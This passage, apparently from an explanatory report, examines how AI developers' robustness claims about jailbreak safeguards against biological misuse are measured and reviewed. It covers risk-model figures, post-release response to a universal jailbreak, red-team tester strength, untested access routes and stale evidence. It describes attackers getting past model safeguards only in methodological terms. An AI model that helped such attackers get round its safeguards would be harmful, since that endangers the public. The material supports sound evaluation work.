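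The output also depends on what other companies do. Timm and colleagues point out that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help. If a poorly guarded rival raised the average chance of success without this developer's assistant from 0.075% to 0.2%, the added damage would fall from $15.5 million to $3 million. The developer's safeguards would then look better on this measure, even though nobody would be safer.

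#### What happens after release

The developer in the example keeps estimating the risk after launch and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appeared suddenly and that nobody could fix. With their example inputs, the annual risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their projects.

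A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to such cases, and to harms that need only a few requests. Several steps in the argument also rest on expert assessment alone, including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask.

### A reviewer's checks

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from her graduate-school journal club: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? In her example, a paper reports less of a protein in treated cells and concludes that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. But the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Robustness claims can go wrong in a similar way, and a reviewer can often spot the signs without running a test.

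| Fault | Symptom |
|---|---|
| A label defines the tier | "Novice" or "sophisticated" appears with no hours, money or skills |
| The testers were weaker than the tier | The claim allows the attacker more hours than any single tester worked, or gives only the testers' combined hours |
| The harm needs less help than the test measured | Only universal jailbreaks count, but a few answers could be enough |
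| Nobody tested an access route | The claim covers a model, but the tests covered one product |
| The evidence is older than the system | The developer changed the model or safeguards after the tests |

Anthropic's wording for one of its capability thresholds shows the trouble with labels. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the threshold as significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to the paper, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, but accepted that the wording, taken "at face value", would cover Opus 4.7 and many existing models. Specifying a budget and a headcount would settle which teams Anthropic meant, but "significant help" would still need a definition.

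Testers sometimes admit that they are weaker than real attackers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report on leading models, acknowledges that its evaluation made little effort to draw out the models' abilities and may not reflect how motivated attackers would prompt them. A reviewer can still use such results, but only for claims about attackers who make a similar effort.

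The Example-4 claim is vulnerable to the third check. The best tester's method worked on 17 of 40 questions, well short of universal. If a trained biologist needed answers to three of the 40 questions, chosen at random, the method would supply all three about 7% of the time. Other testers may have found answers that this one missed, so combining their methods could raise the figure. The claim does exclude attackers who need only a few answers, but shortening it to "safe against biological misuse" in a press release would drop that exclusion.

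The reviewer can ask for a list of every access route to the model and mark the ones that somebody tested. Trusted-access programmes deserve particular attention because GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations had largely focused on standard external deployment and had addressed such programmes less consistently.

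Evidence can go out of date even during a short test. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. A claim published at the launch on 17 November and based on the preliminary findings would have described a variant that OpenAI had already replaced. This update made the model refuse more often, but another could introduce a weakness, so the reviewer needs the date of the last change as well as the test dates.

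### Whether the numbers are too precise

Numbers can make a claim look better founded than it is, which is less of a risk with an obviously vague phrase like "sophisticated attackers". Nobody knows how many hours a typical misuser would spend, and a reader who sees "130 hours" next to "9.5%" may assume that somebody measured both. A company might also design its safeguards to last 130 hours and ignore attacks that take 140.

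The reply is that people can correct an explicit number in a way they can't correct "sophisticated". If the company finds in its records that banned users return with 60 accounts, it can replace 20 with 60, and everyone can see that the old testers no longer match the tier. Clymer and colleagues defend their risk model on similar grounds. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest making cautious choices where the inputs are uncertain, but warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

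This reply is convincing for most of the numbers in the Example-4 claim. The company chose 130 hours as the limit of its promise, so the number may be too low to be useful, but it isn't a faulty measurement. Any reader can recalculate the 9.5% from the test result.

The reply is much weaker for the risk model's $15.5 million, which depends on guesses about rare events. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the figure would be $155 million. With the safeguards on, the expected number of successes would be 0.23 a year instead of 0.023, and a year with no successes would be likely in both cases (79% and 98%). The developer could be wrong by a factor of ten for years before anyone had good evidence of it.

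A developer can avoid some of this by reporting a ratio. In the example, the safeguards remove 88% of the damage that the unguarded assistant would add, whether there are ten attempts or 100 and however much damage each success does. The percentage still depends on the estimated chances of success and on the red team's work, and it drops to 67% if getting past the safeguards takes half as long, so "roughly 67 to 88%" would be a better figure to publish than "87.8%".
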